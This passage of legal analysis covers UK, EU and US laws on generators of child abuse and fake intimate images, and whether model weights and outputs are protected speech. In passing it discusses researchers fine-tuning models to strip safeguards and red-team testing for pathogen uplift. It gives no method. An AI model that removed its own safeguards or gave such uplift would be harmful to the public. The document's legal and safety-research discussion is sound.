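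A law based on a file's contents would restrict the wrong files if applied to abuse images. Suppose a popular general model had memorized one of the hundreds of CSAM images that researchers found in a major training dataset. Under the Munich court's reasoning, everyone who downloaded the model would have a copy of that image, although almost none would know it or want it. But an adapter that produces endless new abuse images might contain no existing picture. An adapter trained on a few dozen recordings of abuse is more likely to have memorized some of them, so existing law might apply to it. A new picture is not in the weights before somebody supplies a prompt and the software supplies a random starting pattern, so it stretches ordinary language to call running the model "conversion".

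The British government evidently agrees. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May 2026, describes models optimized to generate CSAM as "not currently illegal in the UK", although making, possessing or sharing the images was already illegal.

### The British offense

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a generator offense to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. New section 46A makes it a crime to make or adapt a tool for producing child sexual abuse images or "facilitating the creation" of them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool. The maximum sentence is five years, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must register with the police as a sex offender.

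"Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offense can cover weights, adapters and hosted websites. "CSA image" includes the pseudo-photographs and pornographic drawings of children that British law already forbade. An adapter produces nothing without a base model, but the words "facilitating the creation" mean that prosecutors need not show it can make an image by itself.

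The phrase "made or adapted for use" probably comes from the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which covers carrying weapons in public and defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted for causing injury, or one that the carrier intends to use that way. Section 46A has no equivalent of the part about intent, so an ordinary image model does not become a CSA image-generator when its owner decides to misuse it. The factsheet says that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers", but the section has no separate exemption for them, and a developer who built a model for abuse images would be guilty.

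The purpose test could be clearer about whether it depends on what the maker intended, how the file works, or how the maker advertised it. A court could borrow the German constitutional court's test for hacking tools and require observable signs of a criminal purpose.

The provisions on knowledge are harsher. A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defense if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone charged only with possession also has a defense if they prove that another person sent it unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. To "prove" a defense ordinarily means persuading the jury that it is more likely than not to be true. Judges might require only some evidence, as most of the Law Lords preferred for drug offenses in *Lambert*, but the wording does not readily support that reading.

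A careless person can therefore be guilty. If someone downloads a model with an odd name without looking into it, a jury may decide that the name was cause for suspicion, and the maximum sentence is still five years. In *Staples*, the prosecution had to prove that the gun owner knew what he had. Under the British offense, the holder must prove that he did not know, although a model's purpose is much harder to see than a rifle's features.

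Further defenses in section 46B protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The accused must prove these too. Parliament left out the general defense of having a legitimate reason, which British law gives to people who possess the images themselves. It also removed a defense that normally helps victims of slavery and trafficking who commit crimes under compulsion. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025) records that Jess Phillips, then a Home Office minister, moved the amendment on that defense in committee.

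Internet services get separate protection. A company that only carries data, or briefly stores it to speed up transmission, generally commits no offense. A company that stores users' files is protected if it did not know a file was a generator when the user uploaded it and promptly removed or blocked the file on finding out. This protection depends on actual knowledge, so an individual who downloads a suspicious file is in a weaker position than the website that stored it. If a company does commit the offense, any directors and managers who consented to it or connived at it are also guilty.

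The offense was not yet in force on August 25, 2026, when the official text of Part 5 (*Sexual offences and offenders*) of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marked section 72 as prospective. Under section 255, most of the act starts on dates that ministers set by regulation. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only some provisions started on June 29, two months after the act became law, which may be why accounts of it conflict. Ministers had made at least three sets of commencement regulations by mid-October, so the offense may have come into force after August 25.

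### Four holders

Suppose the offense is in force and the police examine the files of four people or companies in England.

The first is a designer with an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion. Having it is lawful because nobody made or adapted it to produce abuse images, even if a determined user could get one from it. Having it would still be lawful if the developer had carelessly trained the model on data that included CSAM, but not if the developer had used that data so that the model could produce abuse images. It also remains lawful if the designer plans to make such an image. Producing the image would be a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, twice the maximum for the generator offense.

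By contrast, a man who has an adapter trained on recordings of abuse is guilty of possession unless he can prove a defense, even if he has never loaded it into a base model. The person who trained the adapter is guilty of making it. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of one child is a harder case, because a parent might make one to put their daughter in a picture book. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation discovered a webpage linking to optimized models with the likenesses of 128 named victims. An adapter from such a page has an obvious purpose, but a prosecutor who had only its weights could not distinguish it from the same file on the parent's laptop, where its purpose would not be obvious.

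A third person downloads a full image model into which a stranger has merged an abusive adapter, replacing the weights *W* with *W + BA* in the earlier LoRA notation. The model can still generate landscapes and film posters, but because somebody adapted it to make abuse images, the whole file is a CSA image-generator. If the downloader wanted it for posters and the file had an innocent description, the defense of not knowing should succeed. But once the downloader learns the truth, keeping the model becomes illegal, even if it is used only for posters. The downloader loses little by giving it up, since the unmodified base model remains lawful and is usually available.

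Hobbyists often merge models that are themselves merges. If somebody averages the abusive model with five others to get better landscapes, the new file inherits some of the abusive training even though its maker didn't intend that. "Made or adapted for use" could refer to the file's history or to the purpose of the last person to change it. The second reading is fairer, because under the first, one abusive model could make thousands of later models illegal. However, the second reading would let a distributor disguise an abusive model with an innocent-looking merge. Courts could address this by asking whether the merge was genuine, and anyone who sells the result knowing it is meant for abusive use may have made or adapted it for that use anyway.

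The fourth holder is a website that stores thousands of users' models. Under section 46B, it need not inspect them all, and it commits no offense if it removes an abusive file promptly after learning about it. This is sensible for a company that cannot tell a model's purpose from its weights, but it also gives the site a reason not to look. The protection covers only storage, and many model websites also let visitors generate pictures on the site's own computers. Since "thing" includes a service, a company that knowingly offered an abusive adapter this way would itself be supplying a generator. The act separately punishes people who run or moderate a website intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. That rule regulates conduct and has an ordinary intent requirement.

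The offense works best against the second holder and is easiest to justify in that case. Most of its risks fall on the third, who may have an innocent use for the file and no easy way to find out what is in it. The Internet Watch Foundation's figures in the factsheet suggest that the underlying problem is growing quickly. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies it found about 13 the year before. The figures don't show how many people made those videos with adapted models rather than ordinary ones.

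### When testing is a crime

The obvious way to test whether a model can produce abuse images is to prompt it for one. If it produces one, the tester has made an illegal image. A researcher studying how easily a model's safeguards can be removed may have to fine-tune a copy, which is an unlawful generator if it is made for producing such images. Someone building a detector needs examples of what it must detect. The people most likely to find these problems early therefore risk prosecution, and companies may respond by releasing models they have not properly tested.

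Britain's exceptions give partial protection. Section 46B's crime-prevention defense is open to anyone, so an academic who studies abusive adapters to block them could rely on it. But the academic would have to prove it after being charged, and few universities would approve research on those terms. A different statute covers any images the work produced, and it requires the person who made an image to prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company that tests its own product mainly to protect its reputation might struggle to meet that requirement.

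The government added a power to authorize testing in advance, which the factsheet calls the Technology Testing Defence. Ministers can make regulations that let relevant organizations possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do. When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, they said they would authorize AI developers and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and that testing could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

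Advance permission is much more useful to a testing laboratory than a defense at trial. It also lets the government require laboratories to store the material securely and provide care for staff who see the images. It probably suits large companies and established charities best. A lone researcher who notices something alarming in a public adapter will not already have permission.

US federal law has had no general exception for testing models. The defense for people with fewer than three images does not help someone who must run hundreds of prompts. *Anderegg* protects obscene images of invented children kept at home, so it would not help a company whose employees make them at work. The main proposal in Congress is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025. It would have a federal agency write voluntary standards for finding and removing CSAM in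 training data, and give limited protection from liability to developers who follow them. This would encourage companies to check their training data, but it would not let them test whether a model can produce CSAM.

Without permission, a developer can still test separately whether a model will draw adult nudity and whether it will draw children in ordinary scenes. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. This testing is legal and fairly informative about a model with no safeguards, but it is a poor test of safeguards designed to block only the combination.

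### Tools for fake intimate images

Tools that "undress" photographs of adults pose a different drafting problem because adults can consent, whereas no one can lawfully consent to images of child abuse. An artist, for example, may want to turn photographs of a willing model into nudes. Britain's second generator offense takes this difference into account. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, punishes people who make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating "purported intimate images". *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, a part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, defines these as images that appear to be intimate photographs or films of a person but are not genuine. The maximum sentence is three years.

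Simply possessing such a tool is not an offense. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's summary, lists possession among the new offenses for both kinds of generator, but section 99 contains no such offense. Under the section, a person supplies a tool for this use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. A notice that an app is for entertainment only therefore does not protect the seller if the app is called something like "Undress Anyone".

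A supplier has a defense if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. For a hosted service, these might include filters, identity checks and the removal of abusive customers. The standard is less clear for a developer that publishes weights, because users can switch off any safeguard outside the model. The developer could remove nudity from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but an adapter can restore the model's ability to generate it. A court could decide that careful work before release was enough, or that the reasonable step was not to release the model if no safeguard would survive. A developer needs this defense only if a reasonable person would say that it supplied the model for making intimate images, a condition that should protect the developers of most general models.

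General products may still come close to falling under the offense. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after users had its chatbot, Grok, undress women in photographs. Nobody would have called Grok a nudification app when it launched. But if a company learns that a feature is widely used this way and leaves it unchanged, a jury might conclude that it now supplies the feature for that use. The Home Office's police guide to the offense, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared on October 15, more than three months after the offense took effect.

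English law punishes toolmakers more severely than users here. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is also a crime, but only magistrates' courts can try it, which limits the sentence, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie's (2026) survey for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The difference is defensible, because one app can serve thousands of users. Most of the foreign laws Bailie describes cover images rather than tools. South Korea punishes creating a sexual deepfake with up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one with up to three. Australia's federal offense covers transmitting such images, with a higher maximum if the sender also made or altered the image.

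The European Union has chosen to regulate products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, added a ban on nudification systems that also covers AI-generated CSAM, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). The ban started applying on December 2, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Companies that break one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

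Other provisions of the AI Act affect how far the ban extends. The duties of users do not apply to individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law must deal with someone who runs a nudification program at home. The act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones, so a developer can't avoid the ban by giving the program away. However, a model becomes an AI system under the act only when further components, such as a user interface, are added, so someone who uploads only an adapter could argue that it is not a system. The act also generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. This rule is more generous to testers than Britain's, but it does not exempt them from national laws against making the images.

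American states have used both approaches. A Tennessee law that took effect in July 2025 makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. It resembles section 46A but requires prosecutors to prove knowledge. California's AB 621, also from 2025, strengthened civil claims over sexual deepfakes and extended them to businesses, such as payment processors and server providers, that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. The law presumes that a business knew if it keeps serving a customer for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what that customer does.

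| Law | Tools it covers | Is having the tool enough? | Knowledge or care | Main maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse images (section 72) | Made or adapted for creating the images | Yes | The accused must prove ignorance and no cause for suspicion | 5 years in prison |
| UK, intimate images (section 99) | Those a reasonable person would say are for creating the images | No | The accused must prove all reasonable steps | 3 years in prison |
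| EU AI Act ban | AI systems for nudification or CSAM | No, for purely personal use | Regulators enforce it by fines | 35 million euros or 7% of turnover |
| Tennessee, child abuse images | Specifically designed for creating the images | Yes | The prosecutor must prove knowledge | Felony prison term |
| California, AB 621 | Deepfake pornography services and businesses that support them | No | The claimant must show knowledge, which the law may presume after notice | Damages of up to $250,000 for malicious conduct |

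Tennessee's combination looks the fairest for possession. The words "specifically designed" exclude general models, and the state must prove the guilt of anyone who holds a tainted merge. Britain's rule will produce more convictions, but some of the additional defendants will be people who should have been more suspicious of a file, which is a weak basis for a sentence of up to five years.

### A similar offense for terrorism or hatred

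In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall considered whether the offense for child abuse images could be a template for dealing with other harmful software. He recommended that the government consider making it a crime to create or possess a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. A chatbot built to radicalize its users would be an example. The proposal is mainly about hatred rather than attack instructions, and Hall thought section 58 might already cover a model specially adapted to provide those instructions.

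Abuse images are an imperfect parallel for hateful writing. British law forbids people to make or keep an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, so a tool built to make one has almost no lawful use. Under the Public Order Act 1986, however, a person who possesses racially inflammatory material generally commits an offense only if they mean to publish or display it and either intend to stir up racial hatred or are likely to do so. Someone may therefore lawfully write a racist pamphlet and leave it in a drawer. Banning possession of a program that could write the pamphlet would punish preparation for something that is not yet a crime, which fails Husak's requirement that the law aim at a harm the state may itself forbid.

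An offense limited to people who supply such a program, or who possess it intending to publish what it writes, would avoid this difficulty. It would also protect a researcher who trains a hateful chatbot to study how it persuades people, or a company that uses one to test a content filter. Juries would still find it harder to identify the program than an abusive image adapter. An adapter's training pictures and labels are usually evidence of its purpose, but a model trained on extremist writing could equally be a propaganda tool, a historian's search aid or part of a moderation system. The law would have to depend much more on what the maker intended and did with the program than on the file.

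## Whether model weights and outputs are protected speech

If an American legislature copied Britain's generator offense, or banned developers from publishing a dangerous model, it would have to defend the law under the First Amendment. A judge would first decide whether the amendment covers what the law restricts. It covers publishing a pamphlet, for example, but not robbing a bank, even for a political reason. If the amendment covers the restricted activity, the judge would then decide whether the law is justified, usually by applying strict or intermediate scrutiny. No appeals court has yet ruled on model weights, so lawyers argue from older cases about computer code.

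### Encryption programs and DVDs

Before a computer can run source code, another program converts it into object code, which consists of ones and zeros. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit considered only the source code of Daniel Bernstein's encryption program. As Judge Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the majority treated it as expression because programmers write source code for people as well as machines, and because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely, test them and check each other's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, because nothing in the record showed that anyone used it to express ideas. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages. The court later withdrew the opinion, so no judge has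 to follow it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. A professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It did not require evidence that anyone had used the code to exchange ideas, because it was enough that programmers could. What the code does mattered only in deciding whether the government could regulate it, which required satisfying intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the government could meet that standard.

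In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit treated code differently depending on its audience. A programmer's commands to a computer are never speech. A programmer's communication to the user of a program may be speech, depending on whether the user has to think about it. The court had earlier denied protection to software that gave traders buy and sell signals to follow mechanically. Code that one programmer shows another is presumptively speech, including object code, since some programmers can read it. Corley still lost, as the law restricted his program because it could make a computer decrypt a disc, and the court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

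Rozenshtein considers "code is speech", a common summary of these cases, a mistake because *Bernstein* establishes only that code can be speech. *Corley* is probably the most useful of the three for predicting how courts would treat model weights, since the court agreed with the defendant that the First Amendment covers code but still ruled against him.

### Files for printed guns

In 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department ordered the group to remove them, on the theory that posting technical data online exports it to foreigners. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to let the group republish the files while its lawsuit continued. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that nobody could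 recall them once they were online, so wrongly allowing publication would do permanent harm, while wrongly blocking it would do only temporary harm. A court could apply the same reasoning to model weights.

The federal government settled in 2018, and New Jersey passed its own law that November. The law makes it a crime to give anyone in the state, except licensed manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights organization argued that all computer code is protected speech.

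On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously ruled against them. Krause wrote for the court that judges cannot assume that the First Amendment covers code, because all code has a function. Whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code burdened by the law communicates ideas. The court told judges to consider:

1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
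2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both;
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected the comparison with music because a written score cannot itself carry out a task. Krause borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery but is still not speech. Treating all code as speech would also cast doubt on laws against viruses and ransomware. Krause found an aeronautical chart a closer comparison, since it conveys information but courts have treated it as a product, like a compass. The Ninth Circuit contrasted such charts with the mushroom encyclopedia in the decision that protected the encyclopedia's publisher.

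The Third Circuit never applied its test to the gun files. In their complaint, the plaintiffs listed file formats and asserted that the files had scientific, artistic and political value, but they did not explain what the files communicated or which of them the law restricted. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add these facts, and they declined. New Jersey therefore won without any court deciding that instructions for printing a gun are not speech.

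Flores and Blackman, the plaintiffs' lawyers, asked the Supreme Court in August to adopt the *Junger* rule instead. They point out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, yet courts treat them as speech and then decide when the government may punish them. This is a good reason not to deny that a file is speech merely because it is useful. But a threat works by frightening someone who understands it, while a printer can follow a file that nobody understands. The lawyers also warn that other courts are taking up the Third Circuit's approach. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal court in Florida adopted the five considerations and denied temporary relief to plaintiffs who had not supplied enough facts to apply them.

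New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition, No. 26-184. The justices requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). By December 2, the Court had not decided whether to take the case. The request suggests at least one justice was interested, but the thin complaint makes this an awkward case for settling the law on code. The petition also asks the Court to resolve a long dispute over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

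### Applying the tests to weights

Weights resemble object code more than source code, because a machine produces them and people cannot read them. The four cases lead to somewhat different conclusions.

| Case | What made code speech | Result for weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* | People read it and actually use it to exchange ideas | Probably not speech, except perhaps among researchers who study models |
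| *Junger* | Programmers can use it to exchange ideas, whatever else it does | Unclear, because the ruling concerned source code |
| *Corley* | It conveys information from one programmer to another | Possibly speech, but a law aimed at what the weights do gets only intermediate scrutiny |
| *Defense Distributed* | The use that the law burdens communicates ideas | Depends on the context, though most distribution probably is not speech |

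Researchers have the best claim that weights are protected speech. A laboratory that publishes snapshots from partway through training, so that others can study how a model learns, is using weights for the kind of testing and peer review that impressed the judges in *Bernstein*. Under the Third Circuit's test, a court could treat a file as speech when it is published for this purpose, but as a product when a company puts the same file inside a photo-editing app. This distinction is sensible, but it gives little guidance to a developer who uploads weights to a public website, where both researchers and app makers will download them.

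### The argument that weights are machinery

The law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein make the best case against First Amendment coverage of model weights in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article defending California's SB 1047. They argue that no human writes or reads weights. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to unpack a medium-sized model. The Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct requires someone to intend a particular message that viewers are likely to understand. Weights carry no such message, they argue, so a law that restricts weights targets what they do.

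People can learn from weights by running experiments on them. Rozenshtein answers with another of Kerr's examples, a new kind of padlock. Letting someone take the lock apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the lock speech. Rozenshtein also considers whether weights are scientific data, like the readings of a seismograph. Even if the First Amendment protects such data, people mainly use weights to operate a machine and rarely as a description of the world.

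Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct, because people do not communicate with each other through them. They add that this fits security research, which treats weights as valuable operational assets that somebody might steal or misuse. That point adds little, because an unpublished manuscript is speech even though its publisher guards it against theft.

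Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. Somebody might publish weights as a protest against regulation, in which case the restriction would have to pass intermediate scrutiny. A restriction might also prevent people from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not speech. Rozenshtein gives the second exception little weight because most people use hosted models. But hosted models do not help someone who needs a model on their own computer to keep medical records private or to modify how it works. Such users are probably becoming more common, since *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that open-weight models were surging in popularity in the United States by October 2026.

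### The argument for strict scrutiny

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the other side has confused two kinds of code. An algorithm is a set of instructions, and courts give laws on instructions intermediate scrutiny. Weights are data on which the algorithms operate. In a language model, they represent an enormous collection of human writing, and Paradis limits the argument to such models. (A model of protein folding would get whatever protection scientific data gets.)

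Paradis then relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies choose what to show. The Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it presents a curated compilation of other people's speech, even if algorithms do much of the curating. AI developers also choose which texts to train on and how much each should count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. The Chinese government audits training data for this reason. If both the texts and their selection are speech, Paradis sees no reason why the finished model should receive less protection.

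The objection that nobody can read model weights would also apply to the pits on a compact disc, and to nearly all electronic speech, which software has to decode. And the Supreme Court has protected music, which has no literal meaning.

The compact disc is a poor comparison because it plays back speech someone recorded on it, whereas a model mostly produces text that nobody wrote, even if it has memorized parts of some famous books. The argument from curation is stronger, but it does not go as far as Paradis wants. It would be a strong objection to a law that told developers to leave socialist books out of their training data. A law against publishing models that can help someone make a pathogen does not tell developers which opinions to include. It applies equally to the model trained on Fox and the model trained on MSNBC, just as the fire code applies to a newspaper's printing plant regardless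 of the paper's editorial judgment.

A better argument for protecting weights is that people use them to speak. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although neither is speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept that the First Amendment protects tools for expression, though less strongly than expression itself. This seems the soundest reading of the current cases. It would let the government restrict a dangerous model but not suppress models in general, and it doesn't require treating the weights themselves as speech.

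### Who speaks when a model answers

Outputs are easier than weights to recognize as speech because they usually consist of words or pictures, but no person may have meant to say them. Salib (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that designers make a chatbot able to say almost anything, including things that neither they nor the user has thought of or would endorse. In Salib's view, a chatbot's answer is no more the asker's speech than another person's answer would be. It isn't the company's speech either, just as a child's words are not the parents' expression. Salib concludes that outputs are not protected speech because they have no protected speaker.

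Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that a company speaks through its model because its employees choose the training data and train the model to give some kinds of answer rather than others. They also argue that users have a right to receive information, and speech rights of their own when they use a model to write or draw something. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology policy group TechFreedom, similarly relies on the rights to information and editorial control. TechFreedom's Barthold (2026) adds the practical argument, in *AI and the First Amendment*, that treating outputs as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers a model may give.

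The argument from editorial control applies to only some outputs. When a company trains its model not to endorse political candidates, the model's refusal reflects a human decision, but a remark that Paul was the best Beatle probably does not. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wrote that an algorithm may simply carry out a human choice, but she doubted whether the same is true when a company hands the decision to an AI system. On this view, a developer could have a strong claim to speech protection for its model's general policies, but almost none for bomb instructions it had tried to stop the model from giving.

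Listeners' First Amendment rights do not depend on there being a speaker who also has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail and did not ask whether a foreign government had any right to send it. Salib accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less stringently, when the government regulates listening or tools such as loudspeakers. *Lamont* would count heavily against Salib's conclusion only if it let the government censor answers freely, and it does not. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how strong the protection is, and *Lamont* suggests it should be strong if a law singles out ideas.

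Judge Anne Conway considered whether chatbot output is protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit in a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on its app. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech and asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit. Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims over defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in it.

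The *Garcia* ruling is narrower than many accounts suggest. Conway refused to dismiss the case at an early stage and left the company free to make the argument again with more evidence. The parties then agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. The Seventh Circuit, by contrast, protected Anderegg's AI-generated pictures without asking who the speaker was. Both results make sense if the right belongs to the user, because Anderegg was defending his own possession of the pictures, whereas the company in *Garcia* was trying to avoid liability for an injury to a user.

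A right to receive outputs does not by itself create a right to publish weights. Trevino and Nikolich accept arguments based on listeners' rights for outputs but treat weights as operational components. This separation holds if people can get similar lawful answers from another model, but not if a law removes so many models that people can no longer get those answers at all. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) similarly expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, but not to protect the model's weights or give the model rights of its own.

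### One ban under three standards

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish a model's weights if tests show that the model substantially helps an untrained person make a pathogen that could kill thousands. The help must go beyond what the person could find in public sources, and the testers may first fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. A broader version would skip the tests and forbid publishing any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A third version would forbid publishing models that express extremist opinions.

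If the First Amendment does not cover weights, the government needs only a rational basis for the law. The first two versions would pass easily, but the third would still fail, because officials cannot suppress opinions by regulating an object. Krause describes a useful precedent, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling data about doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court reasoned that even if the data was a mere commodity, the state had meant to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its goals.

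Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is an important interest, but the government also has to show that the danger is real and that the law will materially reduce it, as the Supreme Court required in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). The tests would help show that the danger is real. Whether a ban would materially reduce it depends on marginal risk, because banning one model may accomplish little if people can already download an equally capable one from a foreign website. Courts give the government some leeway on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

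Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein applied the same standard to SB 1047 and thought the bill would satisfy it. Regulators could have experts try to get a weapon design out of a model, and if the experts succeeded, the developer might have to shelve the model. They compared this to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They expected that a court would object if officials rejected every safety certificate unread or set standards that no developer could meet. The version based on computing power is more doubtful, because it would forbid publishing many models that cannot help anyone make a pathogen and might miss a smaller model that can.

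Strict scrutiny would apply if a court accepted Paradis's argument. It might also apply if weights were speech and the court thought a law about pathogens singled them out by subject. The law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* generally regulated conduct but applied to the plaintiffs because of what they wanted to teach, so the Supreme Court used a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Challengers would suggest removing dangerous biology from the training data, giving the weights only to approved laboratories, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The government could not rely on a general tendency to encourage crime, an argument that failed in *Free Speech Coalition*. But the law in *Holder* survived, and Paradis concedes that laws can survive strict scrutiny in national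 security cases, so a ban based on good tests has a reasonable chance of being upheld.

| What the law forbids people to publish | Weights not covered | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that tests show give substantial help in making a deadly pathogen | Valid | Probably valid | Possibly valid, with strong evidence |
| All models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Valid | Doubtful | Almost certainly invalid |
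| Models that express extremist opinions | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

Whether weights are speech therefore matters most for the broad ban based on computing power. A narrow ban supported by good evidence might survive any of the standards, and censorship of opinions should fail all of them.

### What a license would need

These examples punish developers after they publish. A license would make them ask first, which is a prior restraint if weights are speech. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because Maryland's procedure made it too easy for censors to suppress films that they had no right to ban. It required three safeguards:

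- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the film is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, last for a fixed period and only preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly.

In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit found that the encryption rules lacked these safeguards. Officials normally had 90 days to act on an application but had no deadline once they referred it to the President, and applicants had no meaningful way to challenge a refusal in court. The rules also let officials refuse a license whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. According to von Sohsten, a dissenting judge in the Fifth Circuit's 2016 gun case made much the same complaint about the State Department's rules.

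Mark and Scher distinguish classifying AI research as secret from licensing the release of models. They call classification a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Licensing would be an administrative prior restraint, which they expect courts to allow if the procedure is fair. They also doubt that weights are speech, partly because they read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, though the Ninth Circuit left that question open. Vagle is more cautious and argues that, because the status of weights is unclear, Congress should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is good advice, because the safeguards would take the agency some time and legal work, whereas leaving them out could lead a court to strike down the whole system.

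The *Freedman* safeguards are harder to apply to a model than to a film. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon, but would have to rely on experts to understand tests of a model, and some of the results might be secret. Judge Warren had the same difficulty with the hydrogen bomb article. Missing a deadline is also more serious for a model, because the state can still prosecute a theater after it shows a film, but no later ruling can bring back weights that a developer has published. Yet an unlimited delay can amount to a refusal, because a model may be out of date within months. A statute could give the agency a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and let only a judge extend it, on evidence of a specific danger.

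Mark and Scher see this mismatch between slow agencies and fast development as a major obstacle to licensing. They also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, since courts are unlikely to find so large a power in existing statutes. They say the law should specify when a developer is entitled to approval. That would clarify what process the government owes a developer before denying it a license.

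Not every license needs all of the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without going to court each time it refused one, because the rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Clear standards and access to the courts were enough. A license for every model above a computing threshold would resemble the park permit, but exceeding the threshold is a weak reason to forbid publication. A license that depends on what the model can explain about pathogens has a better justification but would probably need the full *Freedman* safeguards. Congress could limit the threshold to deciding which developers must submit a model for testing, and require the agency to prove danger in court before blocking publication.

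## Export controls, licenses and proposed bans on weights

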